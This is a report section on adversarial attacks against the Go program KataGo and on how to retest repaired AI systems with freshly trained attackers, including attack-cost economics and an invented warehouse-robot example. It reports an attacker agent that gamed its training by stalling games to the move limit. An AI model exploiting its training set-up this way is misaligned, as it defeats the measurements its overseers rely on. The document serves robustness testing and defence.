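### Changing the network, and where KataGo stands now

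The transformer-based Go program described earlier also lost to a ring attack. Even the original attacker, which hadn't trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 search steps. The program misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information doesn't have far to travel. However, it had received only 563 V100-days of training, about a fortieth as much as the 2022 KataGo network, while the attacker trained against it had received nearly five times as much as the program. The experiment shows that a transformer doesn't automatically remove the weakness, but not how a fully trained one would do.

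A mixed design looks more promising, but the evidence is weaker. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers and trained the network on a million games by strong human players. They compared it with a purely convolutional network on 24 games supplied by Wang's team. They estimated the attack's chance of success at 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one, which also played better in general. But nobody trained an attacker against the new design, and KataGo's first repair also looked good before that test.

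The May 2024 figures appear to be the latest published results for a retrained attacker against KataGo. That month the project also began releasing a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because it required extra engineering work. In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the research problem "still unsolved." KataGo released transformer-based networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but it does not measure the new networks' resistance to a freshly trained attacker, which is best treated as unknown as of October 2026.

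### How to run the retest

Replaying the old attack tests only whether the repair stops that attack. KataGo passed this test in May 2023 and again in May 2024, but each time it lost many games to an attacker that had trained against the repaired network. A retest therefore has to include training a new attacker against the repaired system.

The following procedure is for an owner and a tester who have already completed one test:

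1. Freeze the repaired version and record its hash. Use the settings that the owner will deploy. Tseng and colleagues found a large gap between their attackers' results in training and in evaluation, and closed it by making the settings match.
2. Run the old attacker in fresh episodes. If it still succeeds often, return the system for further repair and save the cost of the remaining steps.
3. Compare the repaired version with the old one on ordinary tasks.
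4. Fix the computing budget in writing before training starts. It should at least equal the budget of the original test, and preferably exceed it, because the easiest attack may now be gone.
5. Spend half the budget on new attackers with random starting weights, using several seeds. Spend the other half on further training of the old attacker.
6. Measure the best attackers in fresh episodes, at every search budget or speed setting that users can choose.
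7. Run any successful new attacker against the unrepaired version as well. If it succeeds only against the repaired one, the repair may have created the flaw.

In step 5, half the budget goes to training the old attacker further, which is usually the quickest way to find a variant of the known flaw. The other half goes to a new attacker, which has a better chance of finding a different flaw. The gift attacker, for example, started from the early version that had not yet learned about rings. But the attacker that beat the nine-round defender had the same start and still learned to build rings. Tseng and colleagues did not use random starting weights in these tests, so their attackers may have inherited some habits. If attackers trained from random weights never succeed, a curriculum of weaker targets can help, as it did for the original attack.

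Step 3 needs more episodes than people tend to expect. Over 1,000 games, the win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Detecting a one-point drop in the win rate takes nearly 10,000 games. For a language-model agent, the ordinary tasks should include legitimate emails that resemble attacks, such as a request from the user's manager to forward a file.

The tester should also watch some training episodes, because a new attacker can learn to exploit the training set-up. While learning to beat KataGo, the gift attacker began dragging out games until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers started counting such games as losses, which cut the share to 22%. They then penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses, which cut the share to zero.

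In the invented warehouse robot example, the owner has retrained the navigation policy. The tester has switched off the temporary limit on reversing speed to retest the policy without it.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old attacker | 29% | 0.3% |
| Best of five new attackers, random start | 29% | 12% |
| Best of five runs continuing from the old attacker | Not run | 19% |
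| Recorded warehouse traffic | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Deliveries per hour | 42 | 40 |

The first row alone would suggest that the repair removed 99% of the problem, but the third row suggests it removed about a third. The owner should keep the speed limit in place, continue the repair, and find out why deliveries have become slower.

If the owner then trains the robot on the new attackers, testing against them is no longer an independent check, and the next retest needs fresh attackers. The same applies to GPT-5.6, which resisted the kinds of attack it had trained on far better than the kinds held back from its training.

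The owner and tester should agree in advance on what counts as a pass. Tseng and colleagues propose a demanding standard for Go, under which a system fails if, at some point in a lost game, a person of ordinary skill could have taken over and consistently done substantially better without hindsight. None of the Go networks they tested meets it. A robot's owner could apply a similar standard, with the cautious substitute controller from the first test in place of the person.

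### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

An owner may reply that no repair is perfect and that a repair is already useful if it makes an attack require more computing power. There is evidence that repairs can do this. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go experiments, reports that finding the new attacks took more computing power than attacking an undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues also needed more training for each gain in win rate after KataGo had been trained on rings. They think that training KataGo much more in this way might make the computing power needed to exploit it impractical.

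But the cost of an attack did not rise steadily with each repair. The further training needed to beat KataGo again took 1,155 V100-days in 2023 but only 293 against the May 2024 network, and the second attacker had the higher win rate. At the earlier assumption of one dollar per processor-hour, the cost fell from about $28,000 to $7,000. Luck and better training settings may explain part of the drop. Both attackers also started from earlier ones that were expensive to train, and a real adversary could do this too if someone had published an attacker.

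The nine-round defender took even less compute to beat than the original KataGo when it searched little. After about 500 V100-days, the new attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 search steps, and the original attacker had needed more compute than that to learn to beat the undefended network. The defender took more compute to beat than the original only when it searched more. An owner who claims that a repair has increased the compute needed for an attack should therefore state the setting at which this is true.

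Tseng and colleagues define a system's *training-compute robustness* as the least computing power needed to train an attacker with a given win rate. A successful attack shows that this figure is no higher than the computing power the attack used. No test can rule out a lower figure, because somebody may find a more efficient method. An owner can therefore truthfully say "the cheapest attack we know of costs $7,000", but not "an attack costs at least $7,000".

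The training cost also has to be paid only once. Suppose each successful attack on a product is worth $500 to a thief. A lone thief needs 14 successes to recover $7,000, which might be discouraging. If 100 thieves share the attacker and its cost, each pays $70 and makes a profit on the first success. In Go, a human expert reproduced several of the attacks on defended networks without needing the trained attacker.

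Making attacks harder to find is most useful when the owner can detect new ones and repair the system faster than attackers can replace them. KataGo's developer made two attacks almost completely ineffective within about three months, but he had the game records because the researchers gave them to him, which a criminal would not do. In a board game, an occasional loss during the next repair hardly matters. The owner of the warehouse robot should keep the speed limit even after a successful retest, unless removing it would be safe when the policy fails again.
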